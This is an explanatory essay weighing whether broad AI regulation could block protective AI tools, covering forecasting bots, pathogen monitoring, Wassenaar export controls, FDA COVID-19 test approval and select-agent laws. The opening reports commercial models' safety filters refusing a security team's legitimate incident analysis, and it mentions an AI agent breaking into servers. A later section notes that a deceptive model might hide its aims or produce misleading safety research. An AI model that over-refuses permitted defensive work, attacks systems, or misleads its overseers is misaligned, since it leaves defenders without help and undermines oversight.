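# Can excessive AI regulation block the tools needed to prevent existential catastrophes?

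## The argument and the terms it uses

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team tried to use leading commercial AI models to help analyse the attack. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

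Some people worry that government rules on AI could deprive humanity of a tool it needs to survive. Many researchers regard advanced AI as one of the main threats to humanity, yet some of the same systems could help people stop an engineered pandemic, fix security flaws in critical software or make later AI systems safer. Critics of regulation say that broad rules would stop or delay the helpful uses along with the dangerous ones. Its defenders answer that lawmakers can aim rules at the danger and leave the rest alone. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "excessive", "block" and "regulation" each have several meanings.

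### What the words mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counted both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. Extinction alone would be too narrow a test, because humanity could suffer a similar loss and survive. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives examples of such losses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), including a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence for good and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. A disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people does not qualify if civilisation recovers.

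One of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A stable global regime that blocks further technological change could cause this, so a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe. Most of the debate concerns a different route, in which a rule blocks a tool that was needed to prevent some other catastrophe. Permanent stagnation would also be hard for the people living through it to recognise. Greaves points out that people living just after a seemingly permanent takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. The same applies to a ban, which would prove to have been only a delay if it lapsed after thirty years.

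Regulation means rules that a government makes and enforces, such as statutes, licences and export controls. Safeguards are restrictions that a developer builds into or around its own model, such as refusals and filters. A false positive is a legitimate use that a rule or safeguard wrongly stops. Safeguards stopped the security team at Hugging Face, and the company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures". The episode is good evidence that a restriction can produce a false positive, but only indirect evidence about law. A team blocked by one company's filter can try another model, and a law that bound every developer might remove that option. But a legislature can write exemptions and appeals into a law.

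The line between the two can move. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank noted that norms, markets and technical design constrain behaviour, as law does. His example was Microsoft, which capped the number of queries in each conversation with its Bing chatbot after the strangest outputs turned up late in long conversations. Frank suggested that this cap could inform a requirement for all companies. Conversely, a developer that fears liability may make its filters much stricter than the law requires.

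A protective application is a use of AI that makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Some are defensive, meaning people use them in advance, such as finding a flaw in a power grid's software before an attacker does. Others are for crisis response, such as helping to design a vaccine against a pathogen that is already spreading. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds less obvious candidates, including automated negotiation between rival labs or nations and assistants that help leaders understand a fast-moving situation.

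Many of the capabilities behind these applications are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both harm and protection. For example, a model that can explain how a piece of malware works can help both attackers and defenders. Most of the difficulty comes from this overlap. If protective and dangerous uses relied on different capabilities, lawmakers could restrict only the dangerous ones.

Finally, a rule can "block" a protective application by banning it outright or by delaying it, for instance through a licence that takes a year to get. It can also make the application burdensome to develop, so that a small group gives up or a large one moves its best people onto compliance. Or it can deter people from trying, because their lawyers cannot say whether the project is legal and a legally safer one is available. Deterrence is the hardest of these to measure because it produces no refusals or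 fines, so a count of refusals will understate what a rule has blocked.

The LessWrong post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates some of this with invented stories about safety research. In one, a manager orders a safety researcher to stop investigating a new model's dangerous capabilities and fix its trouble with tattooed and pierced faces, because the regulator won't approve the launch until that is fixed. In another, the regulator refuses a small group the computing power for a harmless experiment on the inner workings of models, while approving huge runs by large labs and defence contractors whose requests fit the form. The author calls the stories archetypes more than predictions. They help show how a rule meant to improve safety could hamper safety work, but they are not evidence of how often this would happen.

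### Four premises and two conclusions

The full argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI applications would make an existential catastrophe less likely.
2. Broad rules would stop or delay those applications.
3. Nothing else would replace them in time.
4. The risk that the rules add in this way exceeds the risk that they remove.

People draw a weak and a strong conclusion from this argument. The weak conclusion is that regulation can block tools that would help prevent an existential catastrophe, which depends only on the first two premises. The strong conclusion is that regulation raises existential risk on balance, which depends on all four.

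Some simple bookkeeping shows the size of the gap. Let D be the chance of a catastrophe that a certain tool would avert if it were ready in time. Let b be the chance that the rule keeps the tool from being ready, and s the chance that a substitute then does the job. The rule adds a risk of about D × b × (1 − s). Call the risk that the rule removes R. The weak claim is true as soon as D and b are above zero, which is a very low bar. The strong claim is true only if

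D × b × (1 − s) > R.

With made-up values of 2 percent for D, one half for b and 80 percent for s, the rule adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the rule also cuts the risk from AI itself by 0.5 percentage points, it makes humanity safer overall, even though it blocked a tool that might have saved everyone.

Bostrom's 2013 paper explains why people in this field care about changes in risk as small as a fifth of a percentage point. Counting only 10^16 possible future lives on Earth, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as 100 million human lives. People often use that calculation as a reason to fear delay, but it multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same enormous number, so it raises the stakes but doesn't show which side is larger.

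Supporters of regulation mostly concede something close to the weak claim. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, complained that the post did not engage with the case for rules against existential risk. Kokotajlo wrote that the people who make that case already know that regulation often stifles progress and that industries can capture their regulators. Repeating these points does not address the disagreement, which is about the size of R and of everything weighed against it.

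The premise about replacement deserves more attention than it gets. A reader's comment on *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay about the Bostrom interview described below, argues that almost every existential risk other than AI has remedies other than AI, so only the benefit AI adds to those remedies should count. The commenter's example, colonies beyond Earth, is a poor one because self-sufficient colonies are much further off than the next pandemic, but the reasoning is right. Someone who argues that a rule would lead to deaths by blocking an AI vaccine tool has to compare that tool with the vaccine researchers, stockpiles and air filters that would exist without it.

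Regulation might also raise existential risk without blocking any protective application. The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns that a regime strict enough to control the world's computing supply would give great power to whoever ran it. Two more of the invented stories on LessWrong involve a ban that drives research to countries less concerned with safety, and a licensing law that leaves three giant firms in charge of the economy. These worries are serious but separate, since a person could accept all of them and still think that protective applications hardly matter.

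### When regulation counts as excessive

The claim that excessive AI regulation raises existential risk is interesting only if we can recognise a rule as excessive before knowing how it affects that risk. If "excessive" means "does more harm than good", the claim is true by definition, and evidence from cyber defence or biology is irrelevant to it.

Breadth is one such test. An over-broad rule restricts many uses unrelated to the danger it is meant to address. Targeted regulation covers only particular capabilities, developers, uses or users, chosen because the danger lies there. Anyone can check which description fits a rule by reading its text and listing what it covers.

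If "excessive" means over-broad, the claim is not true by definition and could turn out to be false. A pause on all large models would be over-broad but might still lower existential risk, if those models are dangerous enough. A narrow rule could also block needed tools. For example, a ban on AI work with dangerous viruses would directly restrict the people who design vaccines against them.

The European Union's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI across many sectors into classes of risk. Frank argued that this would do little about existential risk while limiting the benefits of the technology. That argument is at least specific enough to dispute, because it concerns what the Act covers and what it aims to do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in an essay written after the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 that holding back AI could deny people access to AI-driven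 cybersecurity tools. The institute blamed "overregulation" but offered no clear test for when regulation becomes excessive, and its case was mostly economic.

### Who has made the argument

The premise that AI could protect humanity dates back to at least 2003, when Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, could help to reduce or eliminate other existential risks. His main example was war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then survive superintelligence too. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Taking more care can mean moving more slowly, and much of the later dispute is about how to balance the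 two.

McGinnis, a law professor, later made a legal version of the argument in the essay *Accelerating AI* (2010). McGinnis wrote that AI could be a "fire alarm against dangers from new technologies" and warned that false perceptions of risk could delay or prevent the benefits of new technology. McGinnis wanted the US government to use peer-reviewed grants to fund research on AI that would not endanger people, and to avoid prohibition or heavy regulation. McGinnis argued partly that a ban could never work because AI research "can be done in a garage", which is no longer true of the leading models. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, added that rules are likely to be too broad because regulators cannot tell which lines of research are threatening.

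Bostrom made the best-known statement of the argument to the British magazine UnHerd (2023) in November 2023. Bostrom said it would be "tragic" never to develop advanced AI, and that the growing alarm about its dangers might overshoot into a "permafrost" in which nobody ever builds it. Humanity might then die out by some other means, perhaps synthetic biology. Bostrom called this outcome unlikely, though more likely than a year before, and still wanted somewhat more concern about AI than there was at the time.

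Bostrom also repeated the point about order, this time with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI as three successive dangers. If, for illustration, each had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, a civilisation that met all three would have about a 73 percent chance of survival. If AI came first, went well and then dealt with the other two, the chance would be 90 percent. The higher figure assumes that AI would remove the other two dangers, and Bostrom gave no argument for this in the UnHerd interview. Bostrom added that people need time to prepare for AI. A 2026 paper by Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence formally analyses the trade-off between getting AI early and taking time to prepare.

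Some readers thought Bostrom had recanted in the interview. According to one widely shared summary, he regretted focusing on AI risk. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* called that summary highly misleading, since roughly the first 80 percent of the conversation was about AI's dangers. Bostrom did say yes when the interviewer asked about regret, but he explained that almost nobody had worked on the problem for decades and that many people now recognised it, so there was less need to add to the alarm.

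Bostrom's starting point is common among the people who fear AI most. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In 2022 he wrote that those leaders would regard a future in which humanity never builds AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at the human level, as "the worst catastrophe in history". But Bensinger thinks society is much more likely to do too little about the danger than too much. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* mostly agrees, and puts the chance that humanity never builds AGI at between 1 and 10 percent, provided that AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation holds together for a few decades.

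They differ from Bostrom in their estimates of how hard AI would be to stop, how likely some other catastrophe is in the meantime, and whether a ban would last once fear had made it popular. Bostrom takes seriously the idea that an orthodoxy could become permanent. The essay's author doubts that societies stay stuck in that way. If they don't, most of what looks like permanent prevention of AI is only delay.

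## AI applications that could make an existential catastrophe less likely

If a ban on advanced AI only delays it, the ban does harm when AI would have protected people in the meantime. The argument's first premise is that some AI applications would provide such protection. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt defended that premise in detail in a 2025 paper on AI tools, written for the research nonprofit Forethought, even though they regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today.

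### Three groups of tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put the most promising applications into three groups. One group is epistemic tools, which help people understand what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A government with good forecasts of a new technology can prepare before it arrives, and if rival governments trust the same forecasting system, they can at least argue from shared expectations. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include fact-checking AI and AI that helps with philosophy, since humanity could make a terrible moral mistake without noticing.

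Coordination tools help people reach agreements and keep them. Two AI labs might both prefer to slow down but keep racing because neither trusts the other. An automated negotiator could search far more possible deals than human diplomats have time for, and could take each side's secrets into account without revealing them. A verification tool could then check that both labs were keeping to the deal.

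The third group consists of tools that each address a particular danger, such as automated research into AI safety, stronger information security and monitoring for pandemic pathogens.

Some of these tools reduce risk much more directly than others. A screening program immediately reduces risk when it stops someone from buying the genome of a deadly virus. A forecast helps only if it is right, someone with power believes it, and that person acts well. If each of those steps had a 50% chance of happening, the forecast would help one time in eight.

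Some tools in these promising groups could also do harm, so not every tool in them counts as protective. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, or make extortion threats more credible. People might also use them to commit humanity to a choice before anyone understands it well enough.

### Why a few months could matter

The authors doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies tend to build valuable products soon after they become possible. The speedup may be only weeks or months for a fashionable product, but years for one with few paying customers. They argue that even a small speedup could matter, because a dangerous capability and the protection against it may arrive close together.

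Suppose AI makes it possible to design a new kind of virus in month 12, and a detector for such viruses is ready in month 18. People face the danger without protection for six months. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent in each of those months, having the detector three months sooner removes about 0.3 percentage points of risk. But if the detector was going to be ready in month 6, having it sooner would not reduce this risk, because it would already be available before anyone could design the virus.

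The same arithmetic applies to a rule that causes delay. If the rule delays only the detector by three months, it adds three months without protection, but if it also delays the dangerous capability by three months, the gap stays the same. So critics of broad rules need to show that a rule delays protection more than it delays the danger. When the danger doesn't depend on AI, as with an asteroid, the rule doesn't delay it at all, so any delay to a protective tool adds an equal period without protection.

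Obstacles other than law can also hold a tool back. For example, a health ministry that doesn't trust a pathogen monitor can delay it as effectively as a regulator can. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting specialised training data, writing tests of a tool's performance, reserving computing power for it and preparing institutions to use it.

### Speeding up protection relative to danger

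The paper's proposal is a form of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under Bostrom's 2019 definition, quoted by Wen (2024) in *Differential technology development*, society should "retard" harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. Since this includes restricting harmful technologies, a supporter of differential development can favour regulation, and has reason to object mainly when a rule slows both kinds of technology alike.

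*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into an approach for governments and funders. It cites the precedent of climate policy, where societies advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others. It recommends three kinds of technology that reduce risk: defensive, safety and substitute. Against a dangerous virus, for example, an air filter is a defensive technology, a safer laboratory design is a safety technology, and a way of doing the same research with a harmless virus is a substitute.

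The approach works only if people can predict which technologies will reduce risk and can change when those technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Prediction is hardest for dual-use capabilities.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and one of the best-known advocates of acceleration, added the political condition that defensive technology shouldn't hand more power to a central authority. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) called for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which favours technology that helps defence more than attack. AI safety researchers objected that AGI might be only three years away, which would leave too little time to build all these defences, so society would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism and partly accepted it.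 His first choice was legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, which is much harsher than anything in the AI laws that critics usually call excessive.

### When a tool is needed

To put a number on the premise about replacement, compare the tool with the next best means of doing the same job:

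need = P(catastrophe with the next best means) − P(catastrophe with the tool)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 3 percent with no protection, 1 percent with good masks, air filters and vaccine stockpiles, and 0.8 percent if an AI detection system is added. The AI system accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the total 2.2-point reduction, so a rule that blocked it would remove only that much protection.

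In a story Buterin sets in 2042, a new virus appears, and within a day pocket air testers can detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and about 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Two months later the pandemic is over. AI plays a minor part, mainly as an assistant that steers someone with an immune condition towards safer restaurants. With that much protection, blocking the assistant would hardly change the death toll. But governments may not pay for the filters, so the effect of blocking AI has to be judged against the defences people will really have.

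Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives several reasons why effort on a tool may make little difference. A company may be about to build it anyway, charitable money may only replace what the market would have spent, and later AI systems may make the project trivially easy to repeat. These effects are weakest for tools that the market rewards poorly, and for work that is hard to speed up because it depends on people or biological experiments. A rule that delays a popular commercial product by a few months will therefore often do little damage to safety, but the same delay could matter a great deal if it hit the only group working on a pathogen monitor that has no buyers.

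### What the tools would do against each danger

**Engineered pandemics.** The first chance to stop an engineered pandemic comes when someone tries to make the pathogen. An attacker may need to order DNA from a company, and a screening program can compare the order with the genomes of known pathogens. An AI model could also flag an unfamiliar sequence that would probably have the same effect in the body as one from a known pathogen. If the attacker gets past screening, laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage while software looks for sequences that become more common each week. Health officials can then test people, trace contacts and start work on a vaccine, which AI may also help to design. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak is about 25 times smaller when officials find it two weeks earlier.

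Much of this already exists in some form. Many DNA companies screen their orders, and several countries monitor sewage for viruses. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan news and health reports, warned its customers about the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The pandemic happened anyway, which suggests that detection is of limited use without a fast response. The alternatives to AI are also fairly good, since simpler software can do part of the screening and filters work against viruses that no one has identified.

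The main tool against dangerous AI would be AI that automates safety research. For example, a researcher might ask whether a model is hiding its real aims, and AI agents would write the code for hundreds of experiments, run them and report the results. People would check the reports and use the reliable ones to change how they train or monitor the next model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that with enough automation, making AI safe could depend mostly on how much computing power people devote to it. For this to work, people would have to automate safety research early enough relative to the research that makes AI more capable.

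Researchers already use AI models for parts of safety research, such as writing experimental code and searching other models for bad behaviour. It is hard to know when to trust the results, because a deceptive model could also produce misleading safety research. The alternative is human research at human speed, which might be enough if AI progress were slow but would probably be too little if AI were improving itself quickly. Regulation that slows AI down therefore also reduces the need for automated safety research. AI that finds software flaws could help too, by making it harder for thieves or rogue models to get a powerful system out of a lab.

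AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war mostly by making agreements easier to reach and check. A program can compare satellite images of a missile base over time and pass suspicious changes to a human analyst. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest AI arms inspectors that could examine sensitive information without leaking it. Such an inspector might examine a secret site, report only whether the country was keeping to the treaty, and then have its memory erased. Analysts already use software to search satellite images, but the AI inspector remains a proposal. Both countries would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it, which may be nearly as hard as trusting each other. Without these tools, countries would still have human inspectors, satellites and direct lines between leaders. These are imperfect, but the usual obstacle is that governments don't want an agreement, and better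 software does little to change that.

**Asteroids.** More advanced AI might find the remaining near-Earth asteroids sooner, but the need for it is small. Astronomers have already found more than 90 percent of those wider than a kilometre, mostly with ordinary software. The software links moving dots in repeated photographs of the sky into orbits and calculates whether any will hit the Earth. Astronomers already use machine learning to separate real asteroids from camera faults. With enough warning, a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

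### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting is the epistemic tool with the best public test results. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, runs tournaments that compare AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026 it compared the ten best bots with the professionals on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. A score of zero means the bots as a team did as well as the professionals. The bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the bots' score had since risen to −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

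Other comparisons have had similar results. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) found that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price on the ForecastBench questions that have one. A government could do about as well on such questions by looking up the market price.

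AI forecasters already exist, and they match the best human forecasters but are not more accurate. Their advantage is that they are cheaper and faster. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can answer almost at once. That could matter in a crisis, or for the many offices that would never hire such a team.

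The questions in these tournaments also differ from the ones that matter most for existential risk. A typical Metaculus question is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, while a government deciding on an AI law wants to know what would happen with and without it. Alexander reports that in November 2026 experts still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions like this, and that the systems had done significantly worse on them in a test about a year earlier. Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year, and AI had done it by November. A government that relied on those forecasts would have prepared for much slower progress.

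### How much of the risk the tools could remove

The value of a protective tool also depends on the size of the danger it addresses. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the most widely used estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the following hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate | Approximate size relative to the total |
|---|---|---|
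| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 | 60% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 20% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | less than 0.001% |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 | 100% |

On these figures, a tool that eliminated the risk from nuclear war would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points. Halving the risk from engineered pandemics would be impressive for any set of tools and would lower the total by about 1.7 points. A rule that cut the risk from AI by a fifth would lower it by 2 points, so the rule could block all those pandemic tools and still leave humanity slightly safer. Most of the possible benefit from protective AI is in making AI itself safe. For someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1 in 1,000, the same arithmetic favors the pandemic tools, because engineered pandemics are then a much larger danger than AI.

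The estimates are one person's judgement, made before the current generation of AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", and raises the concern that readers will anchor on them too strongly. In a 2024 update, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with mixed changes for pandemics and AI. The categories also overlap. If AI helps someone design a virus, a rule on AI might both reduce the risk of a pandemic and block a defence against one.

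### When useful applications speed up AI in general

One objection to the Forethought proposal is that work on useful applications might also speed up AI progress in general, leaving society less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. The tools might then add more risk than they removed. This objection is especially important because the largest benefits would come from using AI to make AI safe.

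Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply in their appendices that this depends on the application. A negotiation tool has little to do with the main path of AI research. It might speed the field up by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from the central work, but they expect the effect to be very small either way. Other applications could bring advanced AI noticeably closer, because methods for automating one kind of research may work for another. In those cases, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI came later.

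This is a sensible way to weigh the two effects, but it doesn't show which is larger. The reply works well for negotiation software and pathogen monitors, but less well for automated safety research, since an agent that can design and run a good safety experiment can probably also run experiments that make models more capable. The authors accept that speeding up AI in this way counts against a tool. They claim only that, however bad someone thinks faster AI would be, a tool's benefits will probably outweigh that harm in some cases.

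They also think that slowing risky AI developments should be part of the effort, and they list taxes or heavier regulation as ways to discourage less safe approaches to building AI. They put acceleration first for practical reasons. Almost everyone welcomes a useful tool, and a single group can start building one, whereas a delay hurts people who want the technology, and a developer who stops may be replaced by another.

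## How a rule against harmful uses can stop protective ones

Few AI laws have been in force long enough for anyone to count what they have blocked. But governments have restricted other dual-use technologies for decades, and those restrictions are the best available test of the argument's second premise, that broad rules stop or delay protective applications.

### A definition that covers the defender's tools

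During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (41 at the time) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In 2013 the two governments negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to its list.

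Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the definition had two parts. The software had to be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools" or to defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract data, or change a program's normal path so that the program would run instructions from outside. The controls applied to the technology for developing this software and to products that worked with it, such as the toolkits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies.

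But defenders write code that does the same things. Some security products "hook" into running programs, inserting their own code to watch for an attack. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it is real by writing an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of it.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and emails the company an exploit, which its engineers use to write a fix. Under the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2015, the researcher could have needed an export licence to send that email, or to show the exploit to a foreign colleague at the next desk. The researcher could have avoided the licence by publishing the exploit, since American export law mostly exempts published information, but then criminals would have had it before the fix was ready.

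The American proposal was broader than the international text. It covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. It also removed exemptions for commercially available software and offered none for security research. Security companies, including Symantec and FireEye, and independent researchers objected, and the department withdrew the proposal.

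The international definition took longer to fix. In December 2016 American negotiators failed to persuade the other 40 members to narrow it. A year later the members agreed to exempt technology shared for vulnerability disclosure (telling others about a flaw so someone can fix it) or for responding to a cyber incident. They also exempted software that carries out updates authorised by a system's owner, and limited one of the controls to software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software. A member of the American negotiating group wrote in The Hill that the group had wanted to avoid disrupting internet defences.

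The correction took four years and was only partial. Hinck notes that the definition might still cover legitimate tools whose users are neither disclosing a flaw nor responding to an incident. The United States later adopted its own version. *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes it as complex but broadly permitting legitimate security work. The Commerce Department's guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), includes a question about how to classify technology exported for vulnerability disclosure. A large company can pay a lawyer to answer that question, but a lone researcher may keep quiet about the flaw instead.

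Wassenaar is good evidence that a definition can cover defensive work by accident, but weaker evidence that this did defenders much harm, because the American proposal never took effect and the objections were mostly predictions. An article in Just Security, for instance, warned that unclear wording might deter security providers and raise their legal costs. The European Union did add intrusion software to its control list in 2015, but there were still reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

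### An approval queue in an emergency

On 4 February 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the country's first COVID-19 test, a day after receiving the complete application. The test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Within a week laboratories reported that it didn't work properly, but the FDA authorised no other test until 29 February.

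The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, reconstructed those weeks in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). CDC had sent the test to 115 laboratories, and 26 public health laboratories were having trouble with one of its four components by 12 February. The design was sound, but contamination during manufacturing had spoiled some of the kits. FDA assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing anyway, but on 21 February CDC told it that only seven were.

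Three days later the laboratories' association asked FDA to let some of its members use tests they had developed themselves. On 26 February FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the component that had caused most of the trouble. On 29 February it authorised a second test, from New York State. It also let qualified laboratories start using their own tests as long as they checked them first, notified FDA and applied for authorisation within 15 business days.

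Nineteen days had passed since the first reports of trouble. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows about 80-fold in that time.

FDA reviewed the CDC test about as quickly as it could. The system was weak because every test needed an authorisation, only one had it, and the federal government had no plan for what to do if that test failed. Many laboratories did not know they could apply. Those that did had to show that their test worked, and most developers struggled to get the patient samples or other material needed to show this. The argument's third premise is that nothing else would replace a blocked tool in time. An approval rule can help make that premise true, because the replacements need approval too.

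The FDA division concerned normally handles about 100 test applications a year, but it then received more than 100 a month for three months running. Developers submitted 731 tests for authorisation between January and May 2020. FDA authorised 117 tests in those months, and another 101 of the 731 over the following year. Experience with the system seemed to help. In the watchdog's survey, 20 of the 22 developers who had been through both an emergency authorisation and an ordinary device approval got their first COVID-19 test authorised, compared with 64 of the 159 with no experience. Experienced companies may also have made better tests, so this doesn't prove that the process was unfair to newcomers.

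Relaxing the rule also had drawbacks. Of the first seven laboratories to use the 29 February policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with design or validation. FDA later analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests and found such problems in 82 of them. Those 82 tests did not necessarily give wrong results, and the watchdog called the effect on public health unclear.

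The antibody tests went worse. These tests show whether someone has had the disease in the past, and on 16 March FDA let developers sell them without authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and some came with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection or that FDA had approved them. FDA reversed the policy in May, and by November it had removed 167 from its list of tests allowed on the market.

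The FDA was probably too strict in February and too lax in March. Its 29 February policy was a reasonable compromise because it kept the review but let laboratories start testing first. Reviewing a product after its release works when the regulator can withdraw a bad one before it does much harm. That is plausible for a faulty test, but much less so for the published weights of a dangerous AI model.

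### Compliance costs and pathogen research

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man trained in microbiology and linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from an American culture collection. He used a false letterhead to pass off a private house as a laboratory. No law stopped anyone from acquiring the bacteria, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

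Congress responded in 1996 with controls on the transfer of "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American addresses, infecting 22 people and killing five. Congress extended the controls to possession and use in laws passed in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories had to register, put their staff through security checks, keep detailed records and guard the material. Many of those laboratories were doing protective work, since developing a vaccine against anthrax usually involves working with anthrax.

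Dias and colleagues measured the effect on research in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, left out those that the laws would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the number with the amount of research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover. Morse reports these results:

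| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The control matters because research may have become more expensive for reasons unrelated to the laws. On Morse's figures, the cost per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola, relative to *Klebsiella*. However, Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that the figures for the control stayed the same, in which case the full 5.7-fold and 2.3-fold increases would stand. Anthrax research became much less efficient on either account, but the size of the effect on Ebola research depends heavily on which one is right.

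Even the anthrax result may not be entirely due to the laws. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research being done, or for the rising cost of animals and animal studies in high-security laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their salaries out of grants. Funding grew quickly after 2001, which could by itself lower the number of papers per dollar if some of the money went to new buildings or less productive projects.

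The total number of papers went up. Dias and colleagues also found that new scientists entered the field, though many didn't stay, and that more institutions took part. So the laws made protective research less efficient while the government was spending enough to expand it. A rule with the same burden and no new money could have shrunk the field, and most proposals to regulate AI don't come with a large research budget.

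Scientists' accounts suggest how biosecurity laws made research slower and more expensive. Some researchers told the study's leader, Elizabeth Casman, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. They also had to spend research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory had taken about a month in 1998, while new staff now waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. Her laboratory had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, though some of the obstacles came from army rules and other countries' laws.

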